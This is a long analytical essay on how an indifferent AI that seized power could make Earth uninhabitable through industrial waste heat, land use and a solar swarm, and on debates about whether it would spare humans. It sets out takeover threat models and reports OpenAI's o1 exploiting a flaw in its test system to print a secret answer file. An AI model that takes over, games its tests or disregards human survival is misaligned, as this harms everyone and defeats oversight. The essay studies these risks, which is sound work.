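A war or an economic collapse might leave the AI with only a thousandth of today's world energy use, or 20 gigawatts. It would then reach each limit ten doublings later, a delay of 20 years, 10 years or 20 weeks, depending on how fast its industry doubles. With yearly doubling, solar panels would cover as much area as today's crops after 15 years instead of 5, and industry would release enough heat to warm Earth by 12 °C, not counting feedbacks, after 20 years instead of 10.

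Balbi and Lingam point out that the time to reach a limit is inversely proportional to the growth rate but depends only logarithmically on the starting size. Destroying 99.9 percent of the world's industry would therefore delay 12 °C of warming by about as much as lengthening the doubling time from one year to two. Balbi and Lingam find that even with 1 percent annual growth, a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable in less than a thousand years.

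Survivors would be fairly safe during the extra decade, because the AI's industry would be smaller than humanity's is now. The worst damage would still come in the last few doublings.

### When the heat and the darkness would arrive

The warming rows show when industry would release enough heat to eventually warm Earth to each temperature, but the sea would delay that warming. The next table estimates when the sea surface would reach two of the temperatures, assuming that only the top 70 metres of water warm. Each range runs from the estimate with full feedbacks to the estimate with none.

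| Doubling time | Sea surface 6 °C warmer | Sea surface 12 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 18–19 years | 20–22 years |
| One year | about 10 years | about 11 years |
| Two weeks | about 28 weeks | about 30 weeks |

Feedbacks matter less here than in the first table because much of the heat warms water regardless of how the atmosphere responds. If industry doubles every two weeks, nearly all of the heat goes into water. By the time the sea was 12 °C warmer, industry would be releasing about 700 petawatts, nearly six times what Earth absorbs from the Sun. Land stores much less heat than the sea, so people living near the machines would die well before week 30.

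The time until daylight is lost has to be counted separately, starting when the AI begins mining in space. Growing from 20 terawatts to the Sun's total output takes about 44 doublings, which is 88 years, 44 years or 20 months at the three speeds. But a swarm may grow at a different speed from industry on Earth. The one Armstrong and Sandberg designed would take about 24 years to build with the support of a large industry, and longer if heat limited the mining.

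If the AI began that project on the day it took power, most of the dimming would come after year 22. If its industry on Earth doubled every year, the surface could be deadly a decade before that. If it doubled every two years, the worst heat and the darkness could arrive within a few years of each other. If the AI moved into space early and left Earth's surface mostly alone, the loss of daylight might be the first limit survivors reached.

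### If growth levelled off

Balbi and Lingam describe three paths for a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing: it destroys its own habitat, stops growing, or moves its industry off the planet. An indifferent AI could survive the first path because its machines tolerate far more heat than people do. The other two paths might leave human survivors somewhere to live.

The table shows the effects each level of power use would have if the AI held it constant. The last column assumes all the power ends up as added heat, and it includes feedbacks.

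| Doublings | Power | If it came from panels | Eventual warming if it came from reactors or space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 TW | A quarter of today's cropland area | 0.2–0.3 °C |
| 5 | 640 TW | An area equal to all of today's cropland | about 1 °C |
| 7 | 2.6 PW | 43% of all land | 3–4.5 °C |
| 8 | 5.1 PW | 85% of all land | 6–9 °C |
| 10 | 20 PW | All land and sea | over 20 °C |
| 12 | 82 PW | Impossible | over 40 °C |

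A small population could probably live and farm outdoors while industry stayed at or below 640 terawatts, if people kept away from the mines and smelters. At 2.6 petawatts, there would be much less farmland, or more of it would be in places that are now too cold to farm. At 5.1 petawatts of heat, farming would be possible only at high latitudes, where crops would often fail, and being outdoors in much of the tropics would at times be deadly. At 20 petawatts of heat, nearly everyone would need a sealed shelter.

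If industry stopped growing and ran on deuterium, it could stay at that level for millions of years. If it ran on coal, the Earth would keep getting hotter as carbon dioxide built up in the air. If it ran on solar power, conditions for survivors might improve slightly, because an AI that no longer needed to grow quickly would have reason to replace solar film that lasts a year with durable panels, and to put them in deserts, where each panel produces more.

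The growth would have to stop completely, though. Suppose an industry doubled every year until it reached 640 terawatts, then added 320 terawatts a year, as much as in its last year of doubling. It would release enough heat for 12 °C of warming, with feedbacks, after another 20 to 32 years, compared with about four if it had kept doubling.

Even with constant power, the planet would keep warming for centuries. Jeevanjee (2018), in *The physics of climate change*, explains why with a model that divides the ocean into two layers:

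c dT/dt = F − βT − γ(T − T_D)

c_D dT_D/dt = γ(T − T_D)

T is the warming of the top 100 metres of the ocean, which also sets the air temperature, and T_D is the warming of the deep ocean. F is the added heat, and c and c_D are the heat needed to warm the upper and deep layers by one degree. The planet loses β more heat to space for each degree of surface warming, and γ more heat flows into the deep ocean for each degree of difference between the layers. Both β and γ are about 1 watt per square metre per degree.

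The upper layer adjusts in about 6 years, but only to half its final warming, because the cold water below takes up as much heat as the planet loses to space. The surface warms by the other half as the deep ocean warms, over about 600 years. The table applies these figures to a plateau that would eventually warm the planet by 12 °C. Its last column shows how much warming would remain after industry had shut down and the upper ocean had cooled.

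| Length of plateau | Surface warming by then | Warming left after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 6.3 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 100 years | 6.9 °C | 0.9 °C |
| 300 years | 8.4 °C | 2.4 °C |
| 1,000 years | 10.9 °C | 4.9 °C |

More detailed models give similar results for a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. In *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008), the simulated surface reached 40 percent of its final warming within several years, 60 percent after a century, and nearly all of it after a millennium. *Beyond Forcing Scenarios* (2019) also finds that the climate takes more than 1,000 years to settle. *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* (2011) suggests that most models respond too slowly. If so, survivors would feel the later warming sooner.

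A site could suit a settlement for its first fifty years and then become unsuitable as warming continued. People choosing where to live would need to plan for roughly twice the warming they had seen in the first decade or two.

### If growth moved into space

An AI that moved its factories off Earth would stop adding heat to the surface and might stop taking land. But its growing swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could eventually block Earth's sunlight. The effect on Earth would depend on how large the swarm became and where its waste heat went.

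A swarm that stopped growing early could be almost harmless. If it blocked 0.1 percent of Earth's sunlight and sent no heat back, it would cool the planet by about 0.2 °C. But a swarm that stopped growing once it blocked 6 to 10 percent would freeze the oceans, though this would take several centuries or more. Conditions could seem tolerable for a generation after the swarm stopped growing, and ice could still eventually reach the equator.

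The AI might also keep some industry on Earth, particularly mines, because it had already built them. Survivors would then face less sunlight and continuing pollution.

### If everything stopped

The AI's industry might shut down completely, for example after a war between AIs or a failure that its machines couldn't repair. Nearly all the direct heating would then stop at once, though reactor fuel would keep giving off a shrinking amount of heat.

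Held, Winton and colleagues, in *Probing the Fast and Slow Components of Global Warming*, simulated a similar event by suddenly returning greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate to their preindustrial levels. Most of the warming faded quickly, shrinking to about a third of its size in less than five years. The remaining warming came from the deep ocean. It was about 0.1 °C when they made the switch in 2000, 0.4 °C in 2100, and 1.4 °C in 2300, after those influences had been held constant for two centuries. The model left out changes in ice sheets and vegetation, either of which could keep the real planet from returning to its old climate.

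Warming from a fast-growing industry would be easier to reverse than warming from one whose heat output stayed level for a long time. If industry doubled every year until the surface was 12 °C warmer and then stopped, the deep ocean would have warmed by only about 0.05 °C in Jeevanjee's model. The surface would return to within a degree or so of its old temperature in about 15 years, but few people would be left outdoors to benefit.

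If the AI had been offsetting its heat with reflective particles, a shutdown would at first make the world too cold, because the industry would stop producing heat immediately while the particles would take a year or two to fall out of the air. Temperatures might dip by around 1 °C if the industry had been generating 640 terawatts from reactors, and northern farmers could lose a harvest or two as a result.

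Daylight could also return fairly quickly if the collectors destroyed one another. Lacki estimates that in a full swarm on random orbits at Earth's distance, collectors would start colliding within about two months, and once debris began to spread, it could destroy most of the swarm in days. For a while the dust would block more light than the collectors had, because breaking up a collector exposes the material inside it. Collectors half a millimetre thick, ground into grains a micrometre across, could cover the whole sky several hundred times over. Sunlight would then push the finest grains out of the solar system in roughly the time of one orbit.

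Neatly arranged orbits would last longer. According to *Dust to Dust*, Jupiter's pull could take around 150,000 years to stretch some orbits at Earth's distance enough to cross others. Sunlight might also return too late to melt the ice. In the simulation of sudden darkness, the ice remained after the Sun came back in year 19. Volcanoes would probably need millions of years to release enough carbon dioxide to melt it.

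Carbon dioxide from the AI's fuel would last much longer than its heat. *Atmospheric lifetime of fossil fuel carbon dioxide* compares several models and finds that the ocean takes 2 to 20 centuries to absorb its share of the gas, leaving 20 to 35 percent in the air. Reactions with calcium carbonate remove more over another 3,000 to 7,000 years. If the AI had burned coal for five yearly doublings, about 70 to 120 parts per million of its carbon dioxide would remain after the ocean had absorbed its share, enough to keep the world up to a degree warmer.

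### Soil, species and ores

Land under film panels would reopen within a few years as the plastic tore and blew away. The panels' light-absorbing layers contain a little lead, about 2.4 grams per square metre, or 61 million tonnes for a petawatt of panels. Mixed into the top 15 centimetres of soil, this lead would add about 12 milligrams per kilogram, roughly half of what ordinary soil already contains. Many generations of discarded film could raise the total to a harmful level.

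Soil that rain had washed away or machines had dug up would take far longer to return. Natural topsoil thickens by a centimetre or two every 500 years, according to *Trends in soil organic matter and topsoil thickness under regenerative practices*, so 15 centimetres would take about 4,000 to 7,500 years. In the same study, topsoil on a carefully managed student farm in Washington state grew by 0.86 centimetres a year, a rate that would produce 15 centimetres in less than two decades. But building soil that quickly requires plenty of plant matter, and a stripped region would have little.

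Where soil remained, recovery would depend on how long people or machines had used the land. *Rewilding plants and vegetation* reports that soils can recover quickly after brief farming but may need centuries or millennia after prolonged farming. Some vegetation eventually returns even to badly damaged industrial sites, but a varied plant community depends largely on seed from natural vegetation nearby. A few uncleared valleys could therefore greatly speed up the recovery of the land around them.

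Extinct species would never return, though new ones would eventually evolve. The end-Permian extinction, 252 million years ago, killed perhaps 90 percent of marine species. *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery* estimates that the number of marine species took 5 million years or more to recover. Land plants and animals also took millions of years to recover, according to *Delayed recovery of non-marine tetrapods after the end-Permian mass extinction*.

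Some palaeontologists now think that recovery was faster. *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences*, an interview with Douglas Erwin and Shuzhong Shen, cites a site in China where fish, molluscs and arthropods lived only a million years after the extinction. *Rebuilding Biodiversity of Patagonian Marine Molluscs after the End-Cretaceous Mass Extinction* reports that offshore molluscs in Patagonia regained their local diversity in less than about 500,000 years after the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing single sites with the whole world. Even the shortest of these times is longer than our species has existed, so survivors and their descendants would have to live with whatever plants and animals were left.

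The richest ores and the oil would not return on a human timescale, because they take millions of years to form. But if the AI had kept its industry on Earth, the metal would remain as scrap. The wreckage of a 640-terawatt solar power system would contain about 570 million tonnes of copper and 18 billion tonnes of iron, much of it in power lines and batteries at ground level.

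## What it would cost the AI to leave Earth habitable

An AI would push Earth to these limits only if it kept building there when it could have stopped or gone elsewhere. The rest of the solar system holds far more energy and metal than Earth, so some people expect an AI to leave the planet alone, or at least to spare the people on it because that would mean giving up very little. Others reply that an AI would make even a small sacrifice only if it wanted those people to survive.

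### A billionaire and $77

Earth catches 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so an AI would give up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that it still wouldn't do so. He is responding to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and often argue that superintelligent machines would have no use for Earth when space is so large. Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who runs a luxury-goods company and has about $170 billion. The same fraction of Arnault's wealth is $77, which he could easily afford to send to a stranger, but he doesn't do it just because someone asks. An AI that left Earth its sunlight would likewise have slightly less for everything else it wanted, and the size of the Sun gives it no reason to accept the loss.

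Commenters on the essay found several faults with this comparison. Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one commenter's estimate. That is more than a million times $77, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been correct. He also couldn't give $77 to everyone, since that would take over $600 billion, whereas the AI has only one Earth to spare. Another commenter thought survivors would be asking for something more like a pension than a gift. Suppose Arnault seized your company, which earned $77 a year, and built it into one that earned $170 billion. If you asked him to keep paying you the $77 so that you didn't starve, he would probably agree.

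Other commenters defended Yudkowsky. They argued that Arnault donates to causes he has chosen, and that humanity is only one of countless things to which an AI could devote a little of its resources. Yudkowsky notes that if Arnault gave away all his money at random in $77 gifts, he would fund fewer than three billion of the things he could have funded.

The objections show that rich people often care a little about strangers, but they don't affect Yudkowsky's narrower claim that being rich doesn't make anyone pay for something they don't want. If an AI gives human survival no weight, it makes no difference whether sparing Earth would take a billionth of its income or a trillionth. The comparison with rich people can't show how likely an AI is to be this indifferent, and Yudkowsky relies on other arguments for that.

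Effective accelerationists also overlook that the AI would start on Earth and need the planet's resources before it could build much in space.

### Why an indifferent AI would take what it could

Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would harvest the forests as well as the Sun. Survivors would die if it took their sunlight, even if their bodies were worth nothing to it. Extra energy early on could also help it launch space probes sooner. Because the universe is expanding, probes that leave later can reach fewer galaxies.

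Survivors might hope to trade their labour for sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, a country called Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50 hours to make the same amount. If Freedonia makes all the buns for both countries and trades some of them for hot dogs from Sylvania, which makes most of the hot dogs, each country gets the same food as before with less labour, 25 hours for Freedonia and 45 for Sylvania.

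But this calculation assumes that Sylvania keeps its land. If Freedonia could seize the land and use it better, it might gain more from conquest than from trade. A hectare that feeds one person farming by hand could deliver about 400 kilowatts if it were covered with solar panels, and it is hard to think of any work a person could do that an AI would value more than that power. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once cars replaced them. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people enjoy having them, and an indifferent AI would have no such reason to keep people alive.

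This assumes that the AI always wants more resources. Yudkowsky expects at least some AIs to, partly for commercial reasons. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider that a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. In one security test, the program that OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system and used it to start the program with a command that printed the secret file containing the answer.

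The o1 episode is good evidence that training can make an AI persistent at a task someone has set, but weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy, because the task ended once the model had the answer. Yudkowsky argues more generally that an AI may have many goals, and that it would want the Sun's whole output if a little more energy would always serve even one of them slightly better. Even a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, because that could be the easiest way to get what it wanted.

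### Would machines need a cool Earth?

An AI with no concern for people might still want to protect Earth's climate for its own benefit. James Lovelock, who proposed that living things together regulate the climate, made this argument in his book *Novacene* (2019). The Sun has grown about 20 percent brighter over the past 3.5 billion years, according to *Our Cyborg Progeny*, Meehan Crist's review of *Novacene* in the London Review of Books. Lovelock thought life had kept Earth cool by taking carbon dioxide out of the air.

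Lovelock thought that above an average surface temperature of 47 °C, the planet would slide irreversibly towards a state like that of Venus. In *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from his book, he argues that even silicon-based intelligence could not survive in those conditions, so machines would have to keep the living world going. In another extract, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock (2020) predicts that this shared need will prevent a war between people and machines, "initially at least". He also imagines machines exhibiting live humans as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants.

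Even if Lovelock's limit is right, an AI could stay well below it and still drive every survivor into a sealed shelter. The limit is an average temperature of 47 °C, which is 32 °C warmer than today. Without feedbacks, an industry would have to release about 63 petawatts of heat to reach it, nearly three times the amount that would make outdoor life deadly across much of the planet.

The AI would not need living things to keep Earth cool, either. The Sun's gradual brightening would make no difference for millions of years, and forests can't remove waste heat. Reflective particles or mirrors would cool the planet much faster. Crist points out that it isn't clear why controlling the climate would require people in particular. In his UnHerd review of *Novacene*, Tom Chivers asks what would stop such powerful machines from stripping away the atmosphere or turning the whole planet into processors.

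Lovelock's argument is weakest for an AI that can work in space, because a hot Earth would do it little harm once most of its machines orbited the Sun.

### The price of sparing people

People are more likely to survive if the AI cares about them even slightly. In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He expects that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use.

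A rough calculation supports that figure. A signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 17 billion light-years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light-year, so the volume of space within reach shrinks each year by a fraction of

3 / (1.7 × 10^10) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10.

A month's delay would lose the AI about 1.5 × 10^-11 of everything it could reach, and three years would lose it about half a billionth. Leaving Earth its sunlight would add little to this loss, because Yudkowsky's 4.5 × 10^-10 is a fraction of one star's output, and an AI that spread to other galaxies would have a vast number of stars. Greenblatt estimates that giving people a whole star would take far less than 10^-20 of the AI's resources.

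How much the AI would give up depends on what it preserves. The table combines Greenblatt's notes with his later comments in the Redwood Research discussion. An upload is a copy of a person's mind, made by scanning the brain and run on a computer.

| What the AI preserves | Delay to its expansion | Share of its eventual resources | What survivors would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's environment | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | Probably under a billionth | Outdoor life and farming |
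| People in shelters | Probably under 1 month | Less than for Earth's environment | Sealed shelters only |
| Uploads | Similar to shelters | Perhaps a trillionth | No living bodies |

One commenter thought it could make a very big difference to the AI whether it built its first space industry out of Earth or started from the Moon and Mercury. The delay from leaving Earth habitable depends on how fast industry grows in each place. If the AI stopped at 640 terawatts on Earth, with its panels mostly in deserts, instead of doubling five more times to 20 petawatts, it might start its Dyson swarm with 1/32 as much machinery and need five extra doublings in space. These would take about 40 months in Armstrong and Sandberg's design.

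If industry on Earth doubled once a year, the five doublings here would have taken five years, so moving early would not delay the AI. But if it doubled every two weeks, they would have taken only ten weeks, and moving early would delay the AI by about three years. Greenblatt's upper figure is therefore reasonable even if industry on Earth grows very fast.

### Whether slight concern is enough

Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. With several billion galaxies in reach, a year's delay would lose the AI roughly one galaxy. An AI that preferred a living Earth to a dead one, but preferred an extra galaxy to a living Earth, would not delay its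 expansion to keep Earth habitable.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, one that would lead the AI to use a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on people, however many resources it had. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He considers such kindness fairly natural and thinks AI training could produce a little of it without special effort.

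His critics thought he was generalising from human psychology. An AI that compared every possible use of its resources might never find that supporting people was the best one. Or it might care slightly about so many things that delaying for all of them would sacrifice too much. One commenter estimated that keeping a person comfortable would tie up about eight tonnes of matter. At the limits of physics, that much matter could do as much computing in a second as all of today's computers could do in three billion years.

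This disagreement matters more than the exact length of the delay, and the physics of expansion can't settle it. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### Shelters on a ruined planet

An AI that cares slightly about keeping people alive might still not leave Earth habitable. Greenblatt describes an AI that expands at full speed until it can build shelters, pauses if necessary while it moves people into them, and then finishes its expansion. This would satisfy the AI's concern, and the AI would give up less than if it preserved the land, sea and air.

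Feeding people with crops grown under electric lamps could take far less energy than leaving Earth its sunlight. Growing one person's food this way takes very roughly 10 kilowatts, so feeding eight billion people would take 80 terawatts, about 1/2,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky gives a lower figure of 800 gigawatts, but it counts only the 100 watts that each human body runs on, not the energy lost in producing food.

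Shelters would keep people alive only as long as the AI maintained them and supplied air, water and food. Survivors outdoors could move if a valley became too hot or dry, but people in a shelter on a ruined planet would have nowhere else to go.

The AI might also choose to upload people. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person wouldn't accept it even after reflection, but one commenter suggested that an AI might feel entitled to decide what people would come to accept. Another pointed out that many religious people would find uploading more frightening than dying.

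An AI that cared slightly about humans might still not care about the people now alive. In the same discussion, Soares replied that weak preferences about humans would probably become distorted and that existing people were unlikely to satisfy them best. An AI might prefer, for example, simulated people who constantly praised it or a small population kept as pets.

An AI that also cared about other animals could leave Earth more habitable. One commenter warned that an AI that valued whales and chimpanzees as well as people would have to give up much more, because it would have to preserve whole ecosystems. But those ecosystems couldn't fit in a shelter, so an AI willing to preserve them would have to keep much of Earth's surface habitable.

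### Impatience, mistakes and races

Greenblatt gives three conditions under which slight concern would fail to protect people. The first is that the AI is impatient. His argument fails if the AI would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. An AI that values any result 1 percent less for each year it has to wait would lose about 800 millionths, some 50 million times as much as it would lose from the expansion of the universe in that month. Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs would be less likely to take over, because much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they won. They might also be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

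An AI that cared slightly about people could also fail to protect them through error or neglect. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. Everyone at a construction firm might prefer not to crush a rare snail, but the firm will probably crush it if checking for snails is nobody's job. Greenblatt thinks a very capable AI might do better, but that an AI could still slightly want people to live and never get around to protecting them.

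The last condition is competition between AIs, which could override even a much stronger concern for humans. Binder explains why restraint would be unstable among human governments. If one American state banned automated factories, they would move to a neighboring one. If the United States gave them up, China could build a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building the factories, and Binder expects that at least one would allow them.

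If one AI slowed its growth to keep Earth habitable and its rivals did not, the gap between them would grow quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries of equal size, one that reinvests everything it makes and one that reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. If the AIs' industries doubled every year, an AI that paused for a month to move people into shelters would fall about 6 percent behind. One that accepted three years of delay to preserve Earth would have an eighth of its rivals' industry. If the industries doubled every two weeks, a one-month pause would leave an AI with less than a quarter of its rivals' industry.

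In a race, the AI would have to weigh the resources needed to help people against what it owned at the time, and people would need help while it still owned little. Growing food under lamps for eight billion people would take four times humanity's present energy use. After five doublings, when panels could cover as much ground as today's crops, feeding them this way would still take an eighth of the AI's power. Feeding 800,000 survivors would take only 8 gigawatts, or 0.04 percent of present energy use. An AI under pressure might therefore shelter a small population but let billions starve.

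Rival AIs could agree to slow their expansion, and they might be better than governments at checking whether everyone kept the agreement. But the agreement would have to cover every AI with its own factories, and at least one of them would have to care enough about people to propose it. An AI that ruled alone could spare Earth without an agreement.

### How likely people are to survive

Greenblatt starts with an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He estimates that a small motive would fail to protect them about 20 percent of the time, for the reasons above, which leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that people are protected. The chance is a little higher because the AI might have a much stronger motive or might not want to expand quickly.

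He estimates that industrial expansion has about a 25 percent chance of killing a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance of causing extinction. When he adds deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25 percent. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

In the later discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimates to about a 35 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity and a 25 percent chance that it would cause something close to extinction. He gave a 35 percent chance that the AI itself would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would give it a reason to do so, provided that it cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

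One possible trading partner is an alien civilisation that the AI meets later and that would reward it for having kept humans alive. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which an AI does what distant agents want without communicating with them, because it expects them to reason the same way and do something for it in return. Most of his optimism depends on these kinds of trade, though nobody has detected any of the possible partners. If the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 percent, almost exactly his starting figure. Without trade, the starting figure would fall to 35 percent, and the same calculation would give roughly a 70 percent chance of mass death from expansion.

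Several commenters were more pessimistic. One accepted the outline of the argument but gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. In Greenblatt's calculation, that would raise the chance of mass death from expansion to about 90 percent. Another gave upper bounds of 50 percent for the chance that trade would save people from something like death and 25 percent for the chance that kindness would, but their own estimates were much lower.

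Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects about 89 percent of people to die if an AI takes over. He doubts that people would passively let industry kill them. If they saw the oceans were going to boil, he argues, they would fight, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also considers partial survival unlikely, comparing it to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board. His first point is persuasive for a takeover still under way, but applies less to scattered survivors who have already lost and have no weapons that could threaten the AI.

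In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano agreed that a takeover could well kill billions of people, but he put the chance closer to 50 percent than 99 percent.

The chance that Earth stays habitable must be lower than the chance that people survive, because Greenblatt counts people in shelters, and even people who agreed to be uploaded, as alive. His percentages also average over AIs with some reason to protect people and AIs with none. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if an AI held effectively all power and had no reason at all to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

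## Where survivors could live and what they could rebuild

If the AI neither killed survivors nor helped them, their prospects would depend on how much of the planet still suited people and how fast they could replace what they had lost. The table roughly estimates the best they could expect in each region, excluding land the AI had taken.

| State of the planet | Tropical lowlands | Middle latitudes | High latitudes and highlands |
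|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C warmer than today | Farming between dangerous heatwaves | Farming | Farming |
| 6 °C warmer | Outdoor life for part of the year | Farming with frequent failures | Farming |
| 12 °C warmer | Cooled shelters | Outdoor life in the cool months | Some farming, with cooled rooms for heatwaves |
| About 20 °C warmer | Cooled shelters | Cooled shelters | Outdoor life in winter at most |
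| Over 40 °C warmer | Cooled shelters | Cooled shelters | Cooled shelters |
| Dark, but warmed by a Dyson swarm | Outdoor life without farming | Outdoor life without farming | Outdoor life in thick clothing, without farming |
| Dark and unheated | Outdoor life on coasts for a few years, then heated shelters | Heated shelters | Heated shelters |

### Retreating uphill and towards the poles

In very hot, humid air, the wet-bulb temperature falls by about 3.3 °C for each kilometre of height. Sherwood and Huber found that most places between 45° north and 45° south where it stays below 26 °C all year are more than 650 metres above sea level. The next table gives estimates of how high people would have to live to keep the yearly peak at or below 30.6 °C, the limit measured in laboratory tests of young adults in humid air.

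| Global warming | Height needed where today's peak is typical | Height needed where today's peak is highest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | About 100 metres | About 1,300 metres |
| 12 °C | About 1,500 metres | About 2,700 metres |

Older people would have to live several hundred metres higher than younger people. Even with 12 °C of warming, people could rest outdoors all year in parts of the Ethiopian highlands and the high plateau of the Andes. Crops respond to ordinary air temperature, which falls by about 6 °C per kilometre of altitude, so a tropical farm would have to move about 1,500 metres uphill to stay as cool as it is now. Highland refuges would be small, because only a little over a tenth of the world's land is above 2,000 metres and much of that is Antarctic ice.

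Survivors would have more land to live on if they moved towards the poles, but they would get less relief in summer than yearly averages suggest. In the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, the yearly average temperature falls by about 0.7 °C with each degree of latitude north, but the July average falls by only about 0.4 °C. To escape 12 °C of warming, survivors would therefore have to move about 1,900 kilometres north based on the yearly average, or about 3,300 kilometres based on the July average. The real distances would be longer because high latitudes warm faster than the tropics.

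Matthews, Raymond and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality impacts of the most extreme heat events*, estimate that at 4 to 5 °C above preindustrial temperatures, or roughly 3 to 4 °C above today's, about 40 percent of the world's land would at times be too hot for young adults to keep a steady body temperature, and over 60 percent would be too hot for older adults. Cooler regions such as Europe would mostly escape the heat that endangers young adults. Vecellio and colleagues project about 557 hours of such heat a year in Delhi at 4 °C above preindustrial temperatures, but only 23 in New York. Sherwood and Huber estimate that with 10 °C of warming, nearly half of today's habitable land would become too hot to live in, even by their more generous limit of 35 °C.

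The present arrangement of the continents would help survivors, because much of the land is near a coast or far from the equator. *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly* (Farnsworth, Lo and Valdes, 2023) presents simulations of the single continent expected to form in about 250 million years. Up to 92 percent of it could be uninhabitable for mammals, according to Scientific American's *Pangaea Ultima, the Next Supercontinent, May Doom Mammals to Far-Future Extinction*.

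### What polar land could grow

About 52 million years ago, when the world was perhaps 10 °C warmer than today, Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic had swamps like those of the southeastern United States. Relatives of crocodiles and tapirs lived there, at about 77° north, despite roughly six months of winter darkness (Miller, Tietjen and Beard, 2023, *Basal Primatomorpha colonized Ellesmere Island (Arctic Canada)*). *The palaeobiology of high latitude birds from the early Eocene greenhouse* puts summers at 20 °C or more and winters at or just above freezing. Fossil palms suggest even milder winters, with the coldest month at 8 °C or above, according to *The relation between global palm distribution and climate*. The coldest month on Ellesmere now averages −38 °C or lower.

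A warm Arctic could support a rich ecosystem, but the ancient one on Ellesmere Island had a very long time to develop. Some mammals common farther south, including early horses and true primates, never settled there. The small primate relatives that did live there had teeth suited to hard food, possibly because they had little else to eat in winter.

Survivors would have the same problem with winter. Crops could grow quickly around midsummer, when the pole receives more sunlight in a day than the equator does, but one harvest would have to last until the next. Solar panels would also produce nothing for months. Land between 60° and 65° north would be easier to live on because it has some daylight all year.

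King, Altdorff and colleagues used seven climate models to estimate where it would be warm enough to grow barley and oats (*Northward shift of the agricultural climate zone under 21st-century global climate change*, 2018). About 32 percent of the boreal region, the belt of northern forest, is warm enough now. By 2099, the figure could be 76 percent, or 16.4 million square kilometres. The study set no upper temperature limit, so with 12 °C of warming, some of that land might be too hot.

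Warmth would not make all of this land good for farming. In Canada, people farm only about 9 percent of the boreal land that is already warm enough, mainly because the soil is poor. Much of the new land would also be too dry in summer. About 60 percent of the new land in Eurasia and 40 percent in North America would fall more than 300 millimetres short of the water crops could use during the growing season. Norway and Canada's Atlantic and Pacific coasts would get more rain, making them better places to settle, though farmers there might need to drain their fields.

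If survivors could farm 9 percent of the 16.4 million square kilometres, they would have about 150 million hectares. Farmed by hand at one hectare per person, that would feed 150 million people. The far north is also poor land for solar power, so a solar-powered AI might take it late. Antarctica would be no use for many centuries, even if its climate became mild, because its ice is about two kilometres thick and would take that long to melt.

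### How long a retreat would last

Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, simulated Earth under the brighter Sun of the distant future. A brighter Sun is a useful stand-in for waste heat, since both add energy the planet must radiate away. The table's second column shows the amount of waste heat equal to the extra sunlight Earth would absorb. Carbon dioxide stays at 400 parts per million.

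| Extra sunlight | Equivalent waste heat | Global warming |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 5.3 petawatts | 8 °C |
| 8.1% | 9.8 petawatts | 12 °C |
| 14.3% | 17 petawatts | 21 °C |
| 20% | 24 petawatts | 60 °C |

These results agree well with the earlier estimate that 7 to 11 petawatts would warm the planet by 12 °C once feedbacks are included. They also suggest that 42 °C of warming, roughly where a moist greenhouse begins, would take 17 to 24 petawatts. The formula without feedbacks gives 88 petawatts, so a growing industry would reach that threshold about two doublings sooner than that formula predicts.

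In the simulations, the area suited to complex life grew until warming reached 21 °C, because the ice caps melted and plants spread in the polar regions. At 60 °C of warming, that area had vanished and only microbes could thrive. Complex life here includes plants and animals that tolerate more heat than people do, so the poles might still have forests when people could no longer survive a summer there.

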